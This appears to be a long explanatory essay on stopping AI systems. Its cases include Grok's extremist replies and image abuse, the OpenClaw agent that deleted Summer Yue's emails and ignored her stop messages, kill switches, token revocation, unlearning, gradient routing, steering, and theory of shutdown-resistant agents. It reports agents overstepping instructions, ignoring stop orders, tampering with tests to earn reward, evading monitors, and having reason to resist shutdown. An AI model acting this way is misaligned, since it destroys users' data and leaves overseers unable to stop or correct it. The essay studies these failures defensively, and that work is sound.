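xAI apologised late on July 11. It blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to code that supplies Grok's public account. The update brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

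xAI's staff looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking what changes, and settled on three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts when replying to them.

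Reporters first suspected a different line from these three. An update that weekend had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted that instruction on July 8, as Michigan Public reports. The timing fits xAI's explanation slightly better, because the worst posts came within a day of the July 7 update. But xAI gave few details of its tests, and an accident is less embarrassing for the company than an instruction it had just written on purpose. The July 7 update and the deleted instruction may both have contributed.

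xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system, published Grok's new instructions and let it reply again. This repair was far more selective than the block on text. Grok got its public replies back without a few sentences of instructions, and xAI didn't have to change the model itself, which is a harder job. But finding those sentences took time, and while the staff looked for them, only the block kept new hateful replies off the site.

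### Images, six months later

In January 2026 the problem was images, the output that xAI had left on in July 2025. People were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, often without the consent of those shown, according to RNZ's *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026).

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This is a poor way to separate harmful images from harmless ones. It stops a free user from making a birthday card and lets a subscriber go on undressing strangers. It may still have reduced the harm, because there are fewer subscribers and a payment makes a user easier to trace.

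*Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (Channels TV, 2026) reports that on January 14 X announced Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to TechSpot (2026), this applied to subscribers too. X also planned to block Grok from generating such images where they are illegal. Because the restriction targeted the harm itself, the software had to recognise a real person and judge the clothing, which blocking all text did not require.

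The limit X announced for free users did not cover every way to edit images. The Washington Times (2026) found the next day that free users could still edit them through a button on the site.

Which outputs are safe to leave on depends on the fault. Leaving images on was reasonable when the trouble came from instructions about how to word a reply, but not when users were asking for abusive pictures. Likewise, if the pharmacist blocks the agent's orders but still lets it message staff, somebody should read the messages, because a wrong dose in a note to a nurse could do more harm than a wrong order.

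### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini, and it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. While it was archiving old mail in some of her accounts, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

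The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows it running commands with notes such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times from her phone, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the agent's processes there. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

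Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the harness sends it the conversation so far with each call. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact.

Suppose the window has room for 500 emails and the owner's instruction comes before the first of them. Once the agent has read all 500, the instruction is the oldest part of the conversation, so it is among the first parts to be summarized. If the summary reads "the user wants old mail in this inbox cleared", it keeps the task but omits the order to wait. A small test inbox never fills the window, so weeks of testing on one couldn't have revealed the fault. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

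Her explanation is plausible, though it rests on her own diagnosis. OpenClaw also has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent later offered to record her rule as a permanent one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. That would have made the rule harder to lose, but it would still have been text that the model had to read and follow.

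### Why the stop messages failed

Compaction can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue ordered it to stop, because compaction removes the oldest messages in the conversation and her orders were the newest.

The more likely explanation is how OpenClaw handled messages that arrived while the agent was working. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from that January, OpenClaw held these messages by default until the current run finished, then delivered them together. If Yue hadn't changed this setting, the model never received her orders while it was deleting, so it could not have obeyed or defied them.

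The harness checked incoming messages for a command to stop. It recognised "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". But the word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not work.

OpenClaw's developers changed this within days. The first change, recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added several phrases, including two of Yue's three, and made the harness ignore trailing punctuation. At that point, a test in the code still required the harness to ignore "do not do that". The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list that phrase as a stop command too. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) covered the release and Yue's inbox in the same issue.

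| Time | Yue's message | Stopped the agent in February 2026? | Would stop it from version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The harness now catches all three of her orders, but it still recognizes only the phrases on a list, and "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the one in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. It uses exact matching because a harness that reacted to "stop" anywhere in a message would also end the run when someone wrote "add a stop in Leeds to my itinerary". The current list includes "halt" and no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people often type "wait" without meaning to cancel anything. But a frightened person shouldn't have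 to remember which phrases work, and a stop button on the phone's screen would avoid the problem.

The default for other messages changed on April 29, 2026, according to Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026). OpenClaw now passes a new message to a working agent the next time it calls the model. An unlisted request such as "stop deleting my emails" can therefore work, but only if the model obeys it and only after the current step ends. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message doesn't interrupt an action in progress. If the model has requested several actions in sequence, the harness can skip those that haven't begun, but if it has requested them all at once, they all run.

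Suppose the action in progress is a single command, written by the model, that loops through the inbox and trashes everything older than a week. Once the command starts, the computer runs it without the model. Even a perfectly obedient model would read "stop deleting my emails" only after the loop had finished.

When the user sends a listed phrase, the harness itself cancels the run, clears any waiting messages and stops other agents that the run has started. Its reply to "/stop" includes the number of those agents and serves as confirmation, like a defibrillator's tone. OpenClaw warns users that an ordinary request to stop brings no such confirmation. However, the user has to ask the agent to end any process it has left running in the background, so this part of the stop still depends on the model.

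### What a mail permission covers

Yue's agent could trash her mail because it had permission to. When someone connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail service asks the owner to approve the permissions requested, called scopes. It then issues an access token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to every request. The service checks the token on each request and rejects any that its scopes don't cover. A read-only token can't send mail "even if your code tries", according to Nylas, which sells tools for connecting software to mailboxes.

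Yue had asked for suggestions about that inbox, and making suggestions requires only read access. If the agent had held a read-only token, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, even if the agent had lost her instruction and run the same command in a loop. Because each account can have its own token, the agent could also have kept archiving mail in her other accounts.

Read-only access protects the mail from being changed or deleted, but an agent that can read a mailbox may still reveal its contents if it has any other way to send information out.

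Cutting permissions more selectively than that is harder. The table shows what several permissions allow. The Gmail information comes from Google, and the Microsoft information comes from Graph Permissions' *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*.

| Permission | Read | Draft | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail, send | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gmail, compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
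| Gmail, modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash only |
| Gmail, full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, permanently |
| Microsoft, read and write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An owner might want an agent to read mail and draft replies, but not to send or delete anything. None of these permissions allows exactly that. In Gmail, the owner can combine "read-only" with "compose" to prevent the agent from deleting received mail, but "compose" includes sending. Microsoft's permission excludes sending but includes deleting. Google and Microsoft group the same four functions differently, and an owner can only grant or refuse each group as a whole.

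One way around this is to give the agent a read-only token and have it write its drafts to an ordinary file, from which the owner copies the good ones. Another is to have a small program hold the broad token and allow the agent only to read messages and save drafts. The second is more convenient, but the protection depends on the small program instead of on Google.

Even a narrow permission can cover effects that the owner would like to separate. Suppose the pharmacy's agent emails the pharmacist when a refrigerator warms up, and has also begun emailing wrong orders to the supplier's sales desk. Both need permission to send email, so withdrawing it stops the alerts along with the orders, much as the 737 MAX's cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. The mail service can't block only the orders, because it handles orders and alerts alike as emails.

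The pharmacy could put a program between the agent and the mail service to block any email not addressed to the pharmacist. The check is easy because the address is a separate field, so the program doesn't have to interpret the message. It works as long as the harmful emails and the useful ones go to different people. If the agent were sending the pharmacist false alerts mixed with true ones, the program would be no use, because they would all have the same address.

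Permission to run commands is broader still. OpenClaw reached Yue's mail by running commands on her computer, and the same command-line program could both search the inbox and trash messages. Revoking that permission would have stopped the deletions, but also the searches and much of whatever else the agent did for her. It would have been better to change what the mailbox would accept.

### Withdrawing permissions step by step

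Suppose the pharmacy's agent also manages its email and starts deleting supplier messages. The pharmacist wants the agent to stop deleting and sending messages but keep reading them.

The pharmacy first has to list everything the agent can use. Besides the mailbox, this may include the supplier's website, a shared drive, a password saved in a file, and other agents to which it has passed work. The deletions continue while the list is being made, so the pharmacy should make it when it sets up the agent and keep it current.

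Next the pharmacist replaces the broad permission with a narrow one. A token keeps the scopes it had when the service issued it, so this means issuing a new read-only token and cancelling the old one. Cancelling the old token first stops the harm sooner, but the agent can't read anything until the new one is in place. For a mailbox, a few minutes without reading does little harm. If the same token also gave access to the refrigerator alerts, it would be better to have a read-only one ready in advance.

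Revoking an agent's existing tokens is the step people are most likely to miss. Okta, which manages log-ins for other businesses, has customers stop an agent by disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

Suppose the agent deletes 30 emails a minute, and 2,700 remain in the mailbox when the administrator appears to have switched it off. If its token is valid for another hour and isn't revoked, the agent can delete 1,800 more emails, so leakage is two thirds. If the administrator finds and revokes the token after five minutes, the agent deletes 150 emails, and leakage is about 6%.

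Microsoft's access tokens expire after about an hour, according to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*. The harness normally also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the owner to sign in again. If someone revokes only the access token, the agent may be deleting emails again within seconds. Some services also check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may still accept a revoked token for a while.

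Shorter-lived tokens would limit the damage. If someone forgets to revoke a five-minute token, the agent in this example can send at most 150 emails before it expires. But the harness has to renew its token twelve times an hour, and if the log-in server fails, the agent loses all its access within five minutes, including any access the pharmacy wanted it to keep.

After stopping the agent, the pharmacist still has to deal with its unfinished work. The agent may have asked the mail service to send a message at 8 a.m., or given part of the job to a second agent with its own token. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that stopping the first agent doesn't stop the second. The pharmacist should look for scheduled messages, running processes and copies of the token elsewhere. As with the half-finished change of insulin supplier, somebody also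 has to check for incomplete changes, such as invoices the agent deleted before copying them.

To confirm the stop, the pharmacist can try to delete a test message with the old token, which should fail, and read a test message with the new token, which should succeed. These tests give much stronger evidence than the agent's answer when asked whether it has stopped, or a lack of activity in the mailbox. The mail service's record of deletions is also better evidence than either of those.

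The last step is to restore the deleted email and the agent's permissions. Gmail's "modify" permission doesn't let an agent bypass the trash, so the owner can normally recover what it deleted if somebody notices in time. The owner should restore the agent's permissions one at a time, and only after a repair that suits the cause. If the agent lost an instruction to wait, repeating it in the chat leads to the same failure the next time the context window fills. A harness that blocks every deletion until the owner taps a button avoids this because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

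### Products and emergency procedures

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents. Okta's is entirely manual, so policy violations and strange behaviour do not yet set it off. The company plans to add automatic triggers.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a more elaborate product called Agent Kill Switch. The company claims that an operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, that the stop blocks every route between the agent and its model, and that each use leaves a record nobody can secretly alter. It also claims that a "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. This is useful after a false alarm, but after a real fault it may bring the fault back, because an agent that had already lost an instruction when it was stopped will still lack it when restored. Restoring the agent also doesn't recover the emails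 it deleted.

MuleSoft's levels separate one agent or conversation from another, but they don't separate deleting from reading within the same agent. For the pharmacy, this is a reason to run the orders and the refrigerator alerts as two agents with separate tokens, so that an operator could stop the orders completely without affecting the alerts.

In a guide for businesses, TechTarget recommends keeping the kill switch outside the model's control, practising with it regularly, and having the agent fall back to a limited mode if it loses contact with the switch. It also claims that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. That is too sweeping, but an owner who follows the advice doesn't need to know whether a particular model would ignore a stop command.

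OpenAI told two members of the US Congress in September 2026 that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The letter followed a July incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. For now, automated alerts call researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity themselves unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, The Next Web (2026) reports. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

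Pausing when in doubt is the right default for a research experiment, which can usually wait, but it would be a worse default for an agent that patients depend on. OpenAI has also paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access once it had added monitoring and given users more control, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*.

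Any such procedure depends on somebody noticing the problem. In work on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. Even after a prompt alert, an agent deleting one email every two seconds would get through 900 in the half hour that OpenAI allows its responders. For an agent like Yue's, the harness could automatically pause deletions after the first 20 and still let the agent read email while someone checks.

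## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the attempt to remove one ability from inside a model

In October 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried to make its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong programmer but worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33% for the previous model. Most of the new hacking ability therefore remained, probably because it came with ordinary programming skill. Researchers are working on methods closer to a switch. Some gather an ability into one part of a model so that engineers can disable it, and others suppress it while the model runs.

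### What the removal achieved

K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model got better at exploiting software flaws as training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

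Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Its test covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts at each task.

Without the cuts, the score rose from 33.3% to 90.5% between one model and the next, a gain of 57.2 points. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points to 81%, reversing about a sixth of that gain. If the harm is the whole ability to exploit flaws, leakage is 81 divided by 90.5, or about 90%.

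These figures may understate the effect of the removal, because the uncut version was already close to the maximum score. If each of the three attempts succeeded or failed independently, K3 would succeed on about 13% of single attempts, the uncut version on 54% and the released model on 43%, so the removal would have eliminated more than a quarter of the gain. This correction is rough, since attempts at a hard task tend to fail together, but most of the gain remained on either measure.

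Moonshot, though, only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cut, but the released version scored 81%. That is still high, but an attacker looking for the best free hacking tool gains little from K3.1 Pro.

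### Why programming skill supplies the rest

Programmers fixing a bug and attackers exploiting it start with the same steps. If a shop's website crashes whenever a customer enters a very long name, both have to read the code, work out where the long name causes trouble, and write a test that triggers the crash. Moonshot could have weakened the model's hacking further by cutting its debugging practice, but the model it sells would then have been worse at programming. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its general programming ability evidently survived, though measuring how much was lost would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

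The new model also started from K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Leaving material out of later training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier.

Some of the collateral loss falls on defenders, who often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. Showing this takes the ability Moonshot was trying to reduce. Yet Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years.

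Removing training data before release doesn't work like a switch, because nobody can turn the ability back on for a hospital's security team or turn more of it off after an attack. The developer also has to foresee the harm, whereas a paramedic can use a magnet on an ICD after it starts to misfire. Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot can't recall them. People who have a model's weights can often recover abilities that its developers removed.

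Other methods act at different times, and some are much easier to reverse.

| Method | What engineers do | When | How they reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Leave a subject out of the training material | Before training | Train again with the material |
| Unlearning | Train a finished model to do badly on a subject | After training | Return to a saved copy |
| Gradient routing | Train a subject or behaviour into a removable part | During training | Put the part back |
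| Steering | Adjust the model's intermediate numbers | While the model runs | Stop adjusting |

### Unlearning: removed or only hidden

In unlearning, engineers use texts on the unwanted subject to train the model further until it does badly on that subject, then test it. A common test for hacking is WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

A low score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge and no longer uses it in its answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models that other researchers had put through cybersecurity unlearning. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. Some of the unlearning seemed to work like a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. In effect, the model detects the forbidden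 subject and then answers badly.

Whether hiding knowledge is good enough depends on who holds the model. A magnet suspends an ICD's shocks without removing the device's ability to deliver them. A company that runs a model on its own servers could accept a similar arrangement if ordinary users had no easy way around it. Hiding knowledge gives much weaker protection when anyone can download the model. A low exam score can result from either hidden or removed knowledge, so a developer who reports only the score hasn't shown that the knowledge is gone.

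### Training an ability into a removable part

With gradient routing, engineers decide before training which weights will hold an ability, so they don't have to find it afterwards. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program calculates a gradient, which shows in which direction and by how much each weight should change to improve the prediction. The program then changes all the weights slightly. In gradient routing, engineers set some weights aside as removable, and when the text is about the chosen subject, the program changes only those weights.

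Let R stand for the weights to keep, F for the removable weights, g for the gradient of F, and s for the size of the training step. For a text on the chosen subject, the update is:

- new R = R
- new F = F − s × g

After training, the engineers set F to zero, which deletes whatever the model stored there. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method.

The main advantage of gradient routing is that it tolerates mistakes in sorting the text. Suppose a developer wants a model without biology and uses a filter that misses 5 of every 100 biology articles. If the developer deletes only what the filter finds, the model still learns some biology from the other five. With gradient routing, the removable weights have already learned from the 95 articles the filter caught and can predict much of what the five contain. The prediction errors on those five are therefore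 small, so they cause only small changes to the weights that will stay.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an improved version of gradient routing called SGTM. One experiment trained a small model on synthetic stories in two languages and tried to remove one of the languages. Another trained a model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The researchers measured the loss of other knowledge separately for general topics and for subjects close to biology, where damage is more likely. When some of the text was mislabeled, SGTM removed more of the target knowledge for a given loss elsewhere than either data removal or the original gradient routing did.

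A model trained with the original method also learned very slowly. By the end of training, it was only about as good as a model trained on lightly filtered text was after 20% of its training. The original method therefore needed roughly five times the computation, which few companies would pay for when training a large model.

These were small models, and Wikipedia articles are usually easy to label because their subjects are obvious. Hacking knowledge scattered through millions of ordinary programs is much harder to label, so the method might have worked less well for Moonshot than it did for biology.

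*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, the closest thing to a switch. A GRAM model has a core for general knowledge and several small modules, each for one restricted subject. Labels on the training data determine which module learns from it. For each request, the operator runs the core with the modules the user is allowed and disables the others, so a model with four modules can offer 16 combinations. In the experiments, a single GRAM model approximated five separate models trained on differently filtered data. A developer could give a hospital's security team the hacking module and withhold it from an anonymous user.

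Engineers can let training on a restricted subject change the core as well as the module. The model then becomes better at the subject when the module is on, but keeps more of the ability when the module is off. Engineers have to decide before training whether to accept this tradeoff.

GRAM divides a model by subject, which suits blocking hacking better than solving the pharmacy's problem. An agent uses the same knowledge of drugs to order the wrong drug as to order the right one, so disabling a pharmacology module would stop both kinds of order.

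*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) sorts by behaviour instead. Suppose a programming model, rewarded for passing tests, sometimes passes by tampering with them. The engineers add two small sets of weights to the model, called RETAIN and FORGET. During training, the model makes several attempts at a task and learns from how well each one scored. The program calculates each attempt's contribution separately, so it can treat attempts differently. When a detector flags an attempt as tampering, the program blocks that attempt from changing RETAIN and doubles its change to FORGET. The doubling keeps the total amount of learning about the same, because an attempt that would have changed each set by one unit now changes FORGET by two.

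After training, the engineers disable FORGET. If the training has worked, the model stops tampering but keeps its programming skill. The outcome depends heavily on the detector. If it misses most of the tampering, RETAIN learns to tamper too. If it flags many honest solutions, useful skills end up in FORGET and are lost when it is disabled.

### Steering a running model

Steering leaves the weights unchanged. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that accompany a trait such as malice, flattery or making things up. They had a model answer the same questions under two sets of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the averages:

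v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To suppress the trait, they subtract some of this vector from the activations, h, while the model is writing:

new h = h − a × v

The number a sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in plain ones. The persona vector is the difference, (4, 0). If the activations at some moment are (4, 3) and a is 0.5, steering subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (2, 3), so only the first activation changes. A real layer has thousands of activations, and a persona vector usually changes most of them, including some that the model needs for other tasks.

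Subtracting the vector reduced the traits, but the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell as the researchers subtracted more of it. Adding the vector during training on flawed examples, and stopping afterwards, did less damage. Because the vector already produced the trait in the activations, training changed the weights less to produce it. The FORGET weights work similarly, taking up the unwanted behaviour so that the rest of the model doesn't have to learn it.

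Steering can also change behaviours it was not meant to change. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on two small open models. The targets were bias, harmful answers and invented facts, but some combinations of method and model also changed how much the model flattered users or how it judged moral questions. An operator who steers a model therefore has to retest more than the targeted behaviour.

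An operator can start or stop steering at any moment, whether or not the agent is willing to be corrected. But steering requires access to the model's activations, so a pharmacy that rents its model over the internet can't steer it unless the provider offers that option. Even with access, the pharmacist would need a vector for "orders the wrong drug", and a simple mistake may have no consistent pattern to subtract.

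### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the strongest evidence against separability comes from training meant to change only one thing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

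When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the same kind of training didn't have this effect, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned something like "behave like someone who would secretly do this". So engineers who train a pharmacy's agent to be less careful about one kind of order might find that it becomes careless elsewhere too.

The same phenomenon has also produced some of the best evidence for separability. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to accompany one concept. Turning up one especially influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. A single feature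 could therefore affect bad behaviour on many topics.

Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, the small units inside a layer, may explain both results. They found that further training reuses neuron functions the model learned in its original training. If training on insecure code strengthens an existing villainous character instead of building a new habit, the effect will spread widely, but it will also have a common source that engineers can weaken.

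That makes the toxic persona useful for controlling general malice but poorly suited to controlling one harmful activity, because turning it down affects every topic the persona influences. Turning it down also doesn't help when an agent orders the wrong drug because it misread a label, since malice didn't cause the error.

Networks can also compensate for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one layer of a language model and found that a later layer partly took over its work. Engineers who disable the part that was producing a behaviour may therefore find that another part still produces some of it. This doesn't happen in an ICD, where the circuits that pace the heart don't start delivering shocks when a magnet suspends the shock function.

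Even an accurate map of the responsible parts may become outdated as training continues, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against finding those parts once and then relying on the result. Some of the methods it covers can change a fact that a model states by strengthening or suppressing selected neurons, so the maps contain real information. But companies update their models often, and each update is a reason to test an internal switch again.

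### Neurons with one main job

For years, many researchers did not expect to find separate functions in individual neurons. In a famous example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated ones with the same neurons. If that were generally true, switching off a neuron to remove one concept would damage others at random.

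In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata also examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can do different work. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

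Many of the apparent oddities were extensions of a neuron's main function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and his audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, reports a compatible result from a different method. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

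Other researchers are sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because Cammarata is mostly describing single neurons and Hilton is describing how much of the whole model anyone can explain, which matters more for an off-switch.

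### A readable neuron is not yet a separable behaviour

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that shows why it is difficult to remove one ability. The neuron adds the name "John" to the model's output, both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function, but switching it off to make the model less useful to hackers would also make it worse at Bible questions.

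The pharmacy's model might have a neuron that represents "more than usual". It could contribute both to an oversized insulin order and to an alert that a refrigerator is warmer than usual. Knowing exactly what the neuron does wouldn't help the pharmacist stop the oversized orders and keep the alerts, because both depend on it.

Most behaviours also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If 90% of neurons have one main function and a behaviour depends on 20 chosen at random, the chance that all 20 have one main function is about 12%. Real behaviours don't use neurons at random, so this only illustrates how quickly the chance falls as more neurons are involved.

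*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In its test of one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected sections raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each piece of text, so anyone tracing a behaviour through it has more neurons to follow.

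A behaviour that depends on thousands of neurons could still be switched off separately if nothing else relied on those neurons. To find out whether it can be, engineers have to disable the chosen neurons and measure leakage and collateral loss on tasks that weren't used to choose them. For the pharmacy, they would run the altered model on new stock counts and refrigerator readings, and check that the wrong orders had stopped while correct orders and alerts continued.

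Some early results are encouraging. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and found that using these neurons to steer models worked about as well as using vectors trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, so they may be useful for finding a fault even where switching them off would do too much damage. In that case, the pharmacist could stop the orders from outside the model by withdrawing a permission while the developer looked for the cause.

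## Interruptible and shutdownable agents: whether a partial stop gives an agent reason to resist

An agent that pursues a goal may have reason to resist both a full shutdown and the loss of a single ability, because it expects to achieve less after either. An ICD's firmware has no goals, so a magnet gives it no reason to resist. Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that don't resist shutdown, and some of these should also work for a partial stop. Others rely on the agent being unable to act once it is off, but an agent that has lost only one ability can still act.

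### Why losing one ability could be enough

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the pharmacy's agent earns a point for every shelf it keeps full and expects 100 points tonight. If a shutdown would leave it with none, any plan that prevents the shutdown and uses up fewer than 100 points improves its score. Now suppose the pharmacist only cancels the supplier account, and the agent could still earn 30 points by reminding staff to phone in orders. Preventing the cancellation would then gain it up to 70 points, so the agent has less to lose than in a full shutdown but still has a reason to resist.

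Unlike a full shutdown, a partial stop also leaves the agent running, so it can try to get back what it lost. For example, an agent that has lost its supplier account can still email the sales desk.

To resist being stopped, an agent must have a goal, represent the fact that people can stop it, and have some means of interfering. Thornley's example of a system without the last two is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which people can switch off whatever its goal is. Thornley adds that saying an agent "wants" or "knows" something here can just mean that it acts as if it does.

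Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, say a corrigible agent should accept correction, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure that any new agents it builds are correctable too. They advise against training an agent that has reason to resist and then adding penalties for resisting, because the agent would still search for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

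### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Agents that keep learning while they work can learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Going outside is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. An agent with more options might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

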